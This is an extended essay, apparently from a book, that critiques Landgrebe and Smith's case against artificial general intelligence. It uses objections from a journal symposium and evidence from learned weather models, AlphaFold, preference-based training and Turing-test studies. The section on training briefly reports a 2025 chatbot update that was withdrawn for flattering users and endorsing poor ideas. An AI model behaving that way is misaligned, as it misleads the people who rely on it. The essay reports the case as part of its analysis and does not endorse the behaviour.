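Landgrebe and Smith base their idea of a complex system on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and specifically on Ilya Prigogine's work from the 1950s onwards. Earlier thermodynamics was most successful with systems that settle into equilibrium, as a cooling cup of coffee does. Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1977, studied systems that exchange energy with their surroundings and never settle. His original inspiration was the philosopher Henri Bergson, who held that time produces things that are truly new. Fjelland says in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* that he learned this from Landgrebe and Smith's book.

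What Landgrebe and Smith take from Prigogine is the view that organisms belong among such systems and that science must not treat them as if they were close to equilibrium. He did not show that driven systems are beyond mathematics. In 1968 he and René Lefever published a model of an imaginary chemical reaction, now known as the Brusselator, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A + x^2 y - (B+1)x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = Bx - x^2 y$$

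Here $x$ and $y$ are the concentrations of two chemicals, and $A$ and $B$ are those of two others that an outside supply keeps constant. If $B$ is greater than $1 + A^2$, $x$ and $y$ normally keep rising and falling in a regular cycle. So two short equations can model a driven system if it is simple enough. The difficulty of modeling organisms must come from the other properties, or from all the properties together.

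Their other main source is *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018), a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel. Landgrebe and Smith cite it for the claim that mathematical predictions about complex systems are too unreliable to use in technology. Rapaport found that Thurner, Klimek and Hanel also reject the view that complex systems are incomprehensible, and that they describe such systems as "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith answer that the word refers to algorithms that run in nature, not in computers. The textbook does use the word to contrast complex systems with the "analytic" parts of physics, which rely on equations. But if a natural process follows step-by-step rules, one can try to run those rules on a computer, as researchers in the field often do. Landgrebe and Smith's argument against AGI therefore depends on a further claim of their own, that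 nobody can find out the rules for a whole organism.

### What they count as intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as an AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that can cope with the problems of the human environment "with a degree of adequacy at least similar to that of human beings". In 2019 they had required a general understanding gained through experience. Coping is a matter of performance, so a machine might do it without resembling a brain. The premise that engineers must emulate the human organism therefore needs a separate argument.

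The idea that an AGI would be a model of the human brain gets some support from Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AI. In the APA Blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, they say they conceive of AI as mathematics used mainly to model the functions of the human brain. On that definition, an AGI would naturally be a model of all those functions. But engineers fit language models to text, and DeepMind's engineers first fitted AlphaGo to records of games. Neither group was trying to model a brain. Rapaport also notes that the definition mentions the brain's functions, which something other than a brain might be able to perform.

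Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from Max Scheler (1874–1928), a German philosopher in the phenomenological movement, which Husserl founded to describe the world as people experience it. They consider Scheler's definition the best available. It says that an organism behaves intelligently when it responds sensibly to a situation that is new to both the organism and its species. The response must come suddenly, without trial and error, and must not depend on the number of previous attempts. They give the example of a foraging parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem straight away.

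This standard is demanding even for animals. Scheler knew the work of the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, whose chimpanzee Sultan fitted one bamboo stick into another to reach fruit outside his cage. But Sultan had failed for over an hour with single sticks, and he found the solution while playing with them. Humans solve many problems this way too. Chemists looking for a drug may try thousands of compounds, and the drug they find is no less useful for it.

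The ban on trial and error concerns behaviour in the new situation, so it does not exclude a machine just because it learned by reinforcement. A trained network answers a new input at once, and people also go through years of trial and error in childhood before they can improvise. The definition therefore depends on what counts as new. Landgrebe and Smith say that AlphaGo plays better than people but is not more intelligent, because it cannot solve problems of a sort it has never met. Most games of Go soon reach a position that has never occurred before, so Landgrebe and Smith must be treating a new position in a familiar game as an old situation. That is reasonable, but it shows that the definition needs some measure of how new a situation is, and Scheler says only that it must not be typical. Without such a measure, critics can always say that any problem a machine solves was of a familiar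 sort.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg define intelligence very differently, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On their definition, intelligence is a matter of degree, so every machine that handles more environments than the last one is a step forward. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, reject definitions of this kind as too weak. On Scheler's definition, a machine can pass one test after another without getting closer to intelligence, because each test becomes familiar material for the next machine. Much of the disagreement about progress towards AGI therefore starts with how intelligence is defined.

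The meaning of the conclusion also depends on the definition chosen. If AGI is any system that copes about as well as people do, the conclusion is a bold forecast about machines, and it depends on the doubtful premise that only an emulation of the organism could cope. If intelligence is what Scheler describes, the argument is stronger, but it would allow a machine that does nearly everything people do without counting as intelligent.

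### The tradition of Husserl and Dreyfus

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland places Landgrebe and Smith's book in the tradition that runs from Husserl through Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to Dreyfus. He links it to Husserl's complaint that Galileo and his successors mistook their mathematical description of nature for the world people live in. Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a similar mistake. Landgrebe and Smith turn the complaint into a claim about physics, arguing that mathematics describes well only the parts of nature that people can isolate, idealise or build.

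Landgrebe and Smith accept the connection with Husserl, which is also personal. Smith is an expert on the Austrian phenomenologists, and Landgrebe's grandfather Ludwig was a well-known phenomenologist. Philosophy News calls their book "a sort of spiritual descendent" of *What Computers Can't Do*. The closest match is between Dreyfus's problem of relevance and the context-dependence of complex systems. Dreyfus argued that a programmer could not list in advance the facts that might bear on a horse race, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can list in advance what will belong to a complex system or affect it.

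In other respects Landgrebe and Smith are far from Dreyfus. He followed Heidegger in thinking that people are at home in a world of familiar things, which they use before they think about them. Landgrebe and Smith follow Scheler, who emphasised the human ability to step back from one's surroundings. They distinguish primal intelligence, which lets animals and people adapt to new situations, from objectifying intelligence, which only people have. It lets people see themselves, others and things as objects with their own properties and histories. This is close to what Cantwell Smith meant by taking an object to be an object.

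Landgrebe and Smith also leave less room for exceptions than Dreyfus, who had allowed for an artificial agent with a suitable body. They say that even a device nobody has yet invented would be a logic system. In a footnote to their 2019 paper, they had allowed that a non-human entity might evolve the ability to converse. In the book they deny that people could make this happen, because a machine's phase space is fixed and nobody has a model of how evolution works. Breeders did turn wolves into dogs without such a model, and Landgrebe and Smith joke that there is one way to create intelligence without mathematics, which is to have children. But breeders and parents start with something already alive, unlike an engineer who starts with a computer.

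Russell and Norvig suggested that Dreyfus had refuted only rule-based systems without learning. Landgrebe and Smith can answer this because they regard a trained network as a very long equation. Their claims about the limits of mathematical models therefore apply to it whether people wrote the equation or a computer found its parameters.

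## 2022–2024: objections to the argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. The AI researcher Walid Saba called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI", but most critics who examined it closely were not persuaded. In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* devoted a symposium to the book. Janna Hastings, who works on AI in medicine, wrote the introduction, *In Our Own Image*, and Landgrebe and Smith answered each contributor in the same issue.

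The critics mostly accepted that the brain is a complex system, but they disputed the premise that building an AGI requires emulating it. Some also disputed that nobody can model the brain.

### Whether an AGI has to copy the brain

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Barry Smith's university, distinguishes simulating a system from emulating it. One program simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and emulates it if it also follows the same procedure. For example, one sorting program may swap neighbouring items that are out of order, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Each simulates the other without emulating it. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers only want to simulate human thought. Human ability also varies a good deal, so a machine would only have to get within the human range.

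Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. They write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks, and that driverless cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. But people drive without any such proof and often crash. He would compare the total number of serious accidents involving human drivers with the number involving driverless cars.

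Rapaport adds that a perfect model might even be a handicap, and quotes Cantwell Smith in support. In "Limits of Correctness in Computers" (1985), Cantwell Smith argued that every model leaves out most of what it describes, and that thinking has to be partial too, because someone who took in everything would be unable to act. A balloonist, to borrow another of Rapaport's examples, would gain nothing from a list of what every atom in the balloon was doing. Cantwell Smith would probably not have accepted Rapaport's conclusion about machines, because he thought judgment requires knowing that one's model is partial.

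Landgrebe and Smith replied that perfect emulation plays no part in their argument. They attributed that notion to Rapaport's fascination with perfection, and counted 33 uses of that word and related ones in his essay. They said their point was that nobody has any idea how to emulate human intelligence "at any level of exactness".

Landgrebe and Smith are right that Rapaport misreads "adequate" as "perfect". By their definition, a model is adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose. But in the foreword to their book, where they set out their premises, they say that the "only way" to engineer a machine as intelligent as people is "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system". In their reply, they don't require the emulation to be perfect, but they still require emulation, so they don't answer Rapaport's main objection, that an AGI need not emulate a brain at all.

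The foreword cites a section of chapter 3 and all of chapter 12 as the places where Landgrebe and Smith reject other routes to AGI. In the reply, they say they included chapter 12, on digital immortality, to give the reader "some light relief", so their case against those routes is mainly in chapter 3.

They had a more specific answer to one of Rapaport's questions, which was what turbulence has to do with thinking. They wrote that the blood vessels that supply the neurons are full of turbulence, and that electrical activity in the brain resembles turbulence too. The claim about blood is doubtful. Engineers estimate whether a fluid will flow smoothly from the Reynolds number,

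$$Re = \frac{\rho v d}{\mu}$$

where $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $v$ its speed, $d$ the width of the pipe and $\mu$ the fluid's viscosity. Flow in a straight pipe usually becomes turbulent somewhere above 2,000. For one of the larger arteries in the brain, 3 millimetres wide with blood moving at 0.6 metres per second, the figure is about 550, and for a capillary it is far below 1. Bends and blockages can disturb the flow, but blood in healthy small vessels moves smoothly. The claim about electrical activity is more relevant. Even so, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that thinking depends on the turbulent details, and that a model could not leave them out as the balloonist leaves out the atoms.

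### Impossible, or beyond today's mathematics

Rapaport also thinks the book conflates two claims. The first is that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, which he calls the "Epistemic Cannot". The second is that no method ever could, which he calls the "Logical Cannot". Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but their evidence, a long survey of known methods and why each one fails, supports only the first.

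Landgrebe and Smith do discuss future mathematics, but they say that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that the necessary advance would never be possible, and that nobody today has even a proposal. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus, and people invented it anyway. He also points out that the book lists only three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he names several more, including one that researchers at Buffalo had worked on for some 40 years. The omission is minor, but an argument by elimination needs a complete list of the alternatives.

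In the reply, Landgrebe and Smith gave a different reason for their confidence. They said that human mathematical ability, which almost certainly has a biological basis, extends only to regularities, so irregular processes are beyond it. If true, this would explain why waiting for better mathematics is hopeless. But mathematics can describe some kinds of irregularity very well. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, yet a one-line formula predicts how many atoms in a gram will have decayed by next year. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that this is a regularity in aggregate. But human speech also has regularities in aggregate, and how far a machine could get by exploiting them is an empirical question.

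It is also not obvious that a limit on what mathematicians can work out limits what a fitting procedure can find, since training produces network weights that no one worked out mathematically.

Rapaport misreads the book's claim that approximations of complex systems "deviate exponentially from reality". The claim is about chaos, but he takes it to be about problems that would take a computer too long to solve, and points out that people can still solve some cases of such problems.

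### What "algorithmic" means

Part of the dispute was about the textbook by Thurner, Klimek and Hanel, which calls complex systems "algorithmic". Rapaport took this as evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, who said the word refers to processes in nature.

It helps to see what the textbook means. Thurner, Klimek and Hanel describe a complex system as a set of elements whose states and relations keep changing one another. In simplified form,

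$$\sigma(t+1) = F\big(\sigma(t), M(t)\big), \qquad M(t+1) = G\big(\sigma(t), M(t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ stands for the states of the elements and $M$ for the network of relations between them. Take a group of friends. Their opinions depend on whom they talk to, and whom they talk to depends on their opinions. There is usually no formula that gives the state of the group after a year, so one has to apply the rules step by step. In the "analytic" parts of physics, a formula often gives the answer directly.

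Landgrebe and Smith are right that the word alone does not mean "a computer can predict it". Running $F$ and $G$ on a computer gives useful results only if the rules are accurate and the errors grow slowly. The textbook supports the view that complex systems are hard to predict, but not the view that nobody will ever model one well enough to use the model to build something.

### Whether a logic system can model a complex one

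The book also contains a one-page proof that no program can model a complex system. Every program is a combination of simple computable functions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that any such combination is a model of a logic system, and that running it only adds one more process to the computer, which is itself a logic system.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, replies that this argument confuses a model with the thing modelled. A program that calculates a comet's path runs in a computer but models something outside it. So the fact that every program is a logic system does not determine what it can model.

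His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on a grid of squares, each either live or dead. At every step, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three comes alive, and all others die or stay dead. These rules produce patterns that crawl across the grid, collide and create more patterns. Some arrangements can carry out any calculation a computer can, so there is no general method for telling in advance whether a given pattern will eventually die out.

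Landgrebe and Smith answered that Simon's claim is false. They said that a logic system can produce output resembling that of a complex system in some respects without being a complex system. They compared the Game of Life to Penrose tiling, in which simple rules for arranging two shapes of tile produce a pattern that never repeats.

This answer works against the Game of Life example. The grid and the two possible states of each square never change, so the game lacks the shifting phase space that Landgrebe and Smith think prevents modelling. It is also not a model of any particular natural system. But the answer does not save the short proof, because Simon's main objection does not depend on the Game of Life. Also, an AGI does not have to be a complex system on Landgrebe and Smith's own definition, if its output lets it cope about as well as people do.

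Simon gave a better example in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (*Dialectica*, 2023). A neural network during training has several of the seven properties, or something close to them. Its parameters keep changing, it can settle in one region and never visit the others, as a non-ergodic process does, and a tiny change early on can send it somewhere else. Landgrebe and Smith would presumably reply that the number of parameters, and therefore the phase space, is fixed in advance. But that reply addresses only one of the seven properties, and by their own rule any of the other six is enough.

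### What coping takes

In a paper of 2021, Landgrebe and Smith had relied more on the complexity of the world than on that of the brain. Simon reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Some complex systems have no synoptic and adequate computer model.
2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by having such models of the complex systems around them.
4. So brains are not computers.

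He argues that no single meaning of "cope" makes both the second and the third line true. If coping means doing as well as someone who had such models, then people don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, and people who invest in shares mostly fail to beat the market. If coping means muddling through with rules of thumb that usually work, as travellers do when they pack both sun cream and an umbrella, then people do cope, but the third line is false, because a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

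Landgrebe and Smith said that they make no such argument in the book, partly because humans, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche. Simon mentions a niche, but his objection works equally well for "surroundings". Landgrebe and Smith then agreed that the argument is flawed and said that its first and third lines are false. This is presumably a slip, since the first line is the central claim of their book and denying it would concede the whole dispute.

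Agreeing about the flaw weakens their argument even without the slip. If people manage in a complex world without adequate models of it, a machine's lack of such models is no reason to think it could not. Their case against AGI then depends entirely on the claim that the machine would have to emulate a brain.

### This hurricane or any hurricane

Simon objects to that claim as well. Meteorologists cannot predict a week ahead exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build a computer model that produces hurricanes with realistic sizes, speeds and paths. Similarly, he says, it may be impossible to build a model that makes every choice a particular person would make, but an AGI would only need to be another example of something with human-level intelligence, not a copy of anyone.

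His analogy is the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. It forced every beat onto a coarse grid, so it could not reproduce the slight irregularities of a human drummer. A critic who said that nobody could make music with it would have been wrong, because people used it to make a different kind of music.

The analogy makes the distinction clear, but it assumes a point in dispute. A listener can hear that the machine's output is music, whereas Landgrebe and Smith deny that a machine without the properties of an organism could produce human-level intelligence. They could say that human intelligence depends on those properties as a boat depends on floating, so a model without them would not be a rougher version of the same thing. In the *Dialectica* review, Simon anticipates this answer and replies that it isn't obvious. Engineers want to reproduce human-level intelligence, which may not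 include being as complex as a human. The reply of 2024 does not address the distinction, although it is probably the strongest objection anyone made in the symposium. To answer it, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why human-level intelligence requires human-level complexity, and the fact that the human brain is complex doesn't explain this.

The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten also argues that a brain does much more than produce intelligence, and that nobody knows how many of its processes an engineer would have to reproduce to get intelligence alone.

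### Machines that evolve

In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings accept that nobody can build an emulation of the human brain, but argue that people might instead make something that evolves intelligence, as animals did. Engineers have studied self-replicating machines for use in space, and one of them regards evolution in such machines as a risk to prevent.

Schulz and Hastings's thought experiment begins with a civilisation of inorganic beings, long ago and elsewhere in the galaxy. Its engineers learn to work with carbon compounds and eventually make simple cells that copy themselves. Some of the cells drift through space in frozen matter and reach the Earth, where they evolve into human beings. Schulz and Hastings think this is extremely unlikely but possible. They define a machine as an artefact with specialised working parts, or something that has evolved from one. By that definition,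 if the story were true, people would be machines and would already rule the world.

Landgrebe and Smith dismissed this as close to science fiction. They define a machine as a logic system that humans plan and make for an intended purpose, and on their account no logic system can evolve. By that definition, a self-copying artefact that did evolve would not count as a machine, so "no machine will ever be intelligent" would remain true even if something people had made became as intelligent as they are.

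Landgrebe and Smith have a better answer, which is that nobody could make the first cell. The thought experiment assumes that engineers can create life, and elsewhere in the book Landgrebe and Smith argue that they can't, because even the parts of a cell are complex systems. The nearest anyone has come began in 2010, when a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic copy of a bacterium's genome into another bacterium, which then lived and divided under the control of the synthetic genome. The team later cut the genome down to little more than the genes the cell needed to survive. *Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer et al., 2023) reports that this reduced cell regained the fitness it had lost through the cuts after evolving for 2,000 generations. So people can already redesign an organism heavily and watch it evolve, but they started with a living cell, and a bacterium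 is a very long way from intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith's two replies in the symposium are hard to reconcile. Rapaport asked why nobody could emulate intelligence, and their answer relied on the rule that engineers can make only what they can model mathematically, which they state explicitly at the start of their article. A few pages later they told Schulz and Hastings that testing can replace a mathematical model, as it does for car tyres. So the rule has exceptions, and evolution followed by testing might be one of them.

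The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten writes that people build things they don't understand "all the time", so the complexity of intelligence may not stop anyone from building an AI, but it may mean that nobody can guarantee the AI will be safe. The reviewer offers this half in jest, as the book's hidden message, but it is the best point in the review. Landgrebe and Smith's premise is about prediction, and being unable to predict what something will do doesn't mean being unable to make it.

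### Weather forecasts

The atmosphere is a fair test of the claim that nobody can predict complex systems reliably enough for use in technology. It is chaotic and driven by energy from the sun, and Landgrebe and Smith count the climate among complex systems. Airlines and power companies plan around weather forecasts every day.

Until recently, all the good weather forecasts came from physics. Meteorologists divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) reported that the useful range of these forecasts had grown by about a day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

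Networks now do the same job without anyone giving them the equations of physics. Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, described GraphCast, a network that DeepMind trained on records of the weather from 1979 to 2017. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, as about 235 million numbers each, and predicts the state six hours ahead:

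$$\hat{X}_{t+1} = f_\theta(X_t, X_{t-1})$$

It then treats its prediction as the new present and repeats the step 40 times to reach ten days. To compare forecasts, meteorologists often use a skill score,

$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{reference}}}$$

where $E$ is the typical size of the error. If the reference forecast is typically out by 2.0 degrees and the new one by 1.8, the score is 0.1. The reference for GraphCast was the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), then widely regarded as the best in the world. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90% of 1,380 combinations of quantity, height and time ahead. A later DeepMind model, GenCast, produces many possible forecasts and so gives probabilities. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, found that it beat ECMWF's own set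 of multiple forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, up to 15 days ahead.

ECMWF put its own learned model into regular use alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and added a version that produces multiple forecasts that July. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The American agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with learned models that used a small fraction of the computing power its physics-based models need. NOAA reported better forecasts of the paths of tropical storms but worse forecasts of their strength.

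Models of the atmosphere are therefore adequate in Landgrebe and Smith's own sense, since their errors are small enough for the purposes people use them for. So the claim that no complex system has an adequate model is false. Landgrebe and Smith came close to admitting this in the symposium. They rejected the claim of another contributor, Emanuele Martinelli, that many complex systems can be approximated by simple ones, but allowed that physicists have simplified models of a tiny sample of complex systems, which were hard to find.

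Defenders of the argument can still say that the weather is a special case. Physicists have known the equations of moving fluids since the nineteenth century, and the learned weather models depend on that knowledge. These models train on records from a physics-based model that fills gaps between observations, and they start each forecast from an estimate of current weather that physics-based methods produce. No comparable theory of the brain exists. This is a good reason to think the brain will be much harder to model, but it doesn't show that modeling it is impossible in principle.

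The learned models also have trouble with weather unlike any in their training data. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that ECMWF's physics-based model was still better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. The learned models' forecasts of these records were too mild, and their errors were larger the further an event went beyond the old record. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, found that a network could not forecast the most violent tropical storms after they removed all the strongest ones from its training data. When they removed those storms from only one ocean, the network could still forecast them there, because its training data included similar storms elsewhere. These failures are a case of distribution shift, as Landgrebe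 and Smith would expect, though the second result shows that a network can apply what it has learned in one region to another.

Machine learning has not removed the limit on forecast range. The usual estimate is that day-to-day weather cannot be forecast much beyond two weeks, because small errors grow too fast. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, got skilful forecasts from GraphCast beyond 30 days, but only by using later observations to adjust the starting point, which no real forecaster can do. Learned models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that one such model did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

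If an AGI had to predict its surroundings a month ahead, this would matter a great deal. People can't do that either.

### Protein structures

In a 2022 paper, *What AlphaFold Teaches Us about Deep Learning with Prior Knowledge*, Landgrebe discussed DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into. He called it an achievement "at the very apex of human culture", but he also compared the way its designers chose the network's structure to alchemy, Dreyfus's word for AI in the 1960s. In the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith used the paper to argue that AlphaFold is not creative, because it does very well on proteins similar to known ones and underperforms on families whose structure nobody has found by experiment.

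A protein is a chain of amino acids, and AlphaFold has to work out where each one ends up. It relies heavily on evolution. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across related species, they are probably in contact, since a change in one has to be matched by a change in the other. The designers also built in some geometry. For any three amino acids,

$$d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC}$$

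so the distances between them have to be consistent, and the network repeatedly adjusts its estimates with such triangles in mind. This is the prior knowledge in Landgrebe's title.

The best test of new structures is a contest in which entrants predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The judges use a score from 0 to 100 that averages the percentages of amino acids lying within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre):

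$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, where a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment. Its median was 87.0 on the hardest targets, for which it had no usable similar structure to start from. The best median in that category two years earlier was below 60. So Landgrebe was right that the program does somewhat worse on new structures, but "underperforms" overstates the gap.

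He would have had a stronger case if he had spoken of proteins with few known relatives. Jumper and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. Chowdhury and colleagues (2022) narrowed this gap in *Single-sequence protein structure prediction using a language model and deep learning* with a system that needs no related sequences. It did better than AlphaFold on proteins without relatives, but less well on most others.

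Proteins that switch between two shapes are a harder test. Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, generated more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold. AlphaFold predicted both shapes for 35% of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not. This supports Landgrebe's view that the program mostly exploits patterns in its training data, and suggests that it predicts the usual end result of folding without a good model of the forces involved.

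How much this counts against the modelling premise depends on whether a folding protein is a complex system. By Landgrebe and Smith's rule it is, because its parts interact in ways that depend on what they are. AlphaFold would then be a second counterexample to the claim that complex systems have no adequate models. If Landgrebe and Smith now require all seven properties, AlphaFold is not a counterexample, because a protein settles into a stable shape and its list of parts doesn't change. They would then need to show that an AGI has to model something with all seven.

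Protein designers have also used networks to make proteins that never existed in nature. Watson and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, designed proteins to attach to chosen targets, and about one in five of those they tested did so. They used a network to propose good candidates and laboratory tests to eliminate the bad ones, without a model of the whole behaviour of a cell or even of the protein. Landgrebe and Smith accept this method for tyres. It also works for proteins because a laboratory can soon find out whether a protein attaches to its target, whereas nobody has an equally clear test for general intelligence.

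## 2022–2026: what chatbots showed about conversation and judgment

Alan Turing proposed a well-known test of conversation in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that reinforcement learning could not produce a machine able to pass it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2026 researchers had run versions of Turing's test with strangers, friends and groups, in English and in Finnish. There is no comparable test for judgment in Cantwell Smith's sense, but chatbots' mistakes provide some evidence about it.

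### A score for conversation

Landgrebe and Smith thought that conversation, unlike Go, offered nothing to score. They considered letting a computer work out the score from observed behaviour, but rejected the idea because they thought too few patterns in dialogue recur often enough for this to work.

They overlooked that people can say which of two replies they prefer without being able to say why. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such preferences to train simulated robots and programs that played video games. By September 2019, other OpenAI researchers were using them to change a language model's style. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the version of this method behind ChatGPT.

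Contractors first write good answers to sample requests, and engineers train a language model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and a contractor ranks them. From many such rankings, the engineers train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a number. If $r(x,y)$ is the number for answer $y$ to request $x$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

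$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%. Finally, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model's current probability distribution over answers, $\pi_0$ is its distribution before this stage, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Without the penalty, training tends to find strange texts that the reward model overrates.

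Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on some 33,000 requests. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Although the requests were a tiny sample of what people might ask, the learned preferences carried over to requests whose answers nobody had ranked. This is good evidence that Landgrebe and Smith were wrong to reject a learned score.

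They still had a point, because a reward model's score measures what people like, and people like some things that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Whether people notice

The most careful tests of whether people can recognise a chatbot come from two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The judge always wrote first, and nobody could send two messages in a row. The judges and the people they chatted with were 126 of the university's students and 158 people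 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games. They then ran 396 more with new participants, who had to keep talking for 15 minutes. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

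| Machine | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Judges who could not tell GPT-5 from a human would have taken it for the human in about 75 of its 150 games, usually within six either way. They did so in 89, slightly more often than guessing would predict. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not simply guessing throughout.

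Chatbots had improved quickly. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), by the same researchers, had used an easier design, in which a judge talked to only one witness. GPT-4 passed as human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on its instructions, compared with 66% for real people.

These results contradict the forecast that users would notice at once. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because judges mostly did not test for it. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI, so a machine can win by not behaving as people expect a machine to. Jones and Bergen also point out that the human witnesses had no instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old, and might have done better if they had.

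A more serious limitation is that the models without a persona mostly did worse than chance. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A later experiment in Finland casts some doubt on this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment given to human participants and asked it to write its own instructions. They added only a requirement that its answers be as long as the human's.

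Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail because there is far less Finnish than English text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose incorrectly, and 3 were undecided. That is very close to chance, but the sample is small, and the result is also compatible with judges being right about two times in three. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes but averaged only about five questions each.

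Many of the Finnish judges went wrong by treating colloquial language as a sign of a person. Those who relied on how the answers were written did worse than chance, while those who looked for memories, tastes and feelings did a little better. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test with rock climbers as judges. The model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, which is the sort of failure Fjelland would expect of a machine without a body. In Jones and Bergen's games, however, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. They suggest this is because people have written so much about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on their face. Both results may be right, since climbers, unlike most people talking to a stranger, know what to listen for.

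Landgrebe and Smith can say that none of these games met their standard. In 2019 they said that Turing's own version of the test was not a useful criterion for AGI. They wanted a conversation of any length, aloud and face to face, in which the machine sometimes took the initiative. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), participants could at least join in when they liked. Seventeen people and 19 models talked in groups of four for three minutes and then tried to identify the humans. They sometimes mistook models for people.

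Spoken conversation is still harder for machines. *Human or Machine?*, a 2026 study of systems that listen and reply in speech, reports that people classified 73% of dialogues correctly, and 84% of those between a person and a machine. For speech, this result supports Landgrebe and Smith by the standard they set. But listeners may recognise a machine by its voice, however good its replies, so the result does not show that machines converse worse aloud than in writing.

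### Attachment and long exchanges

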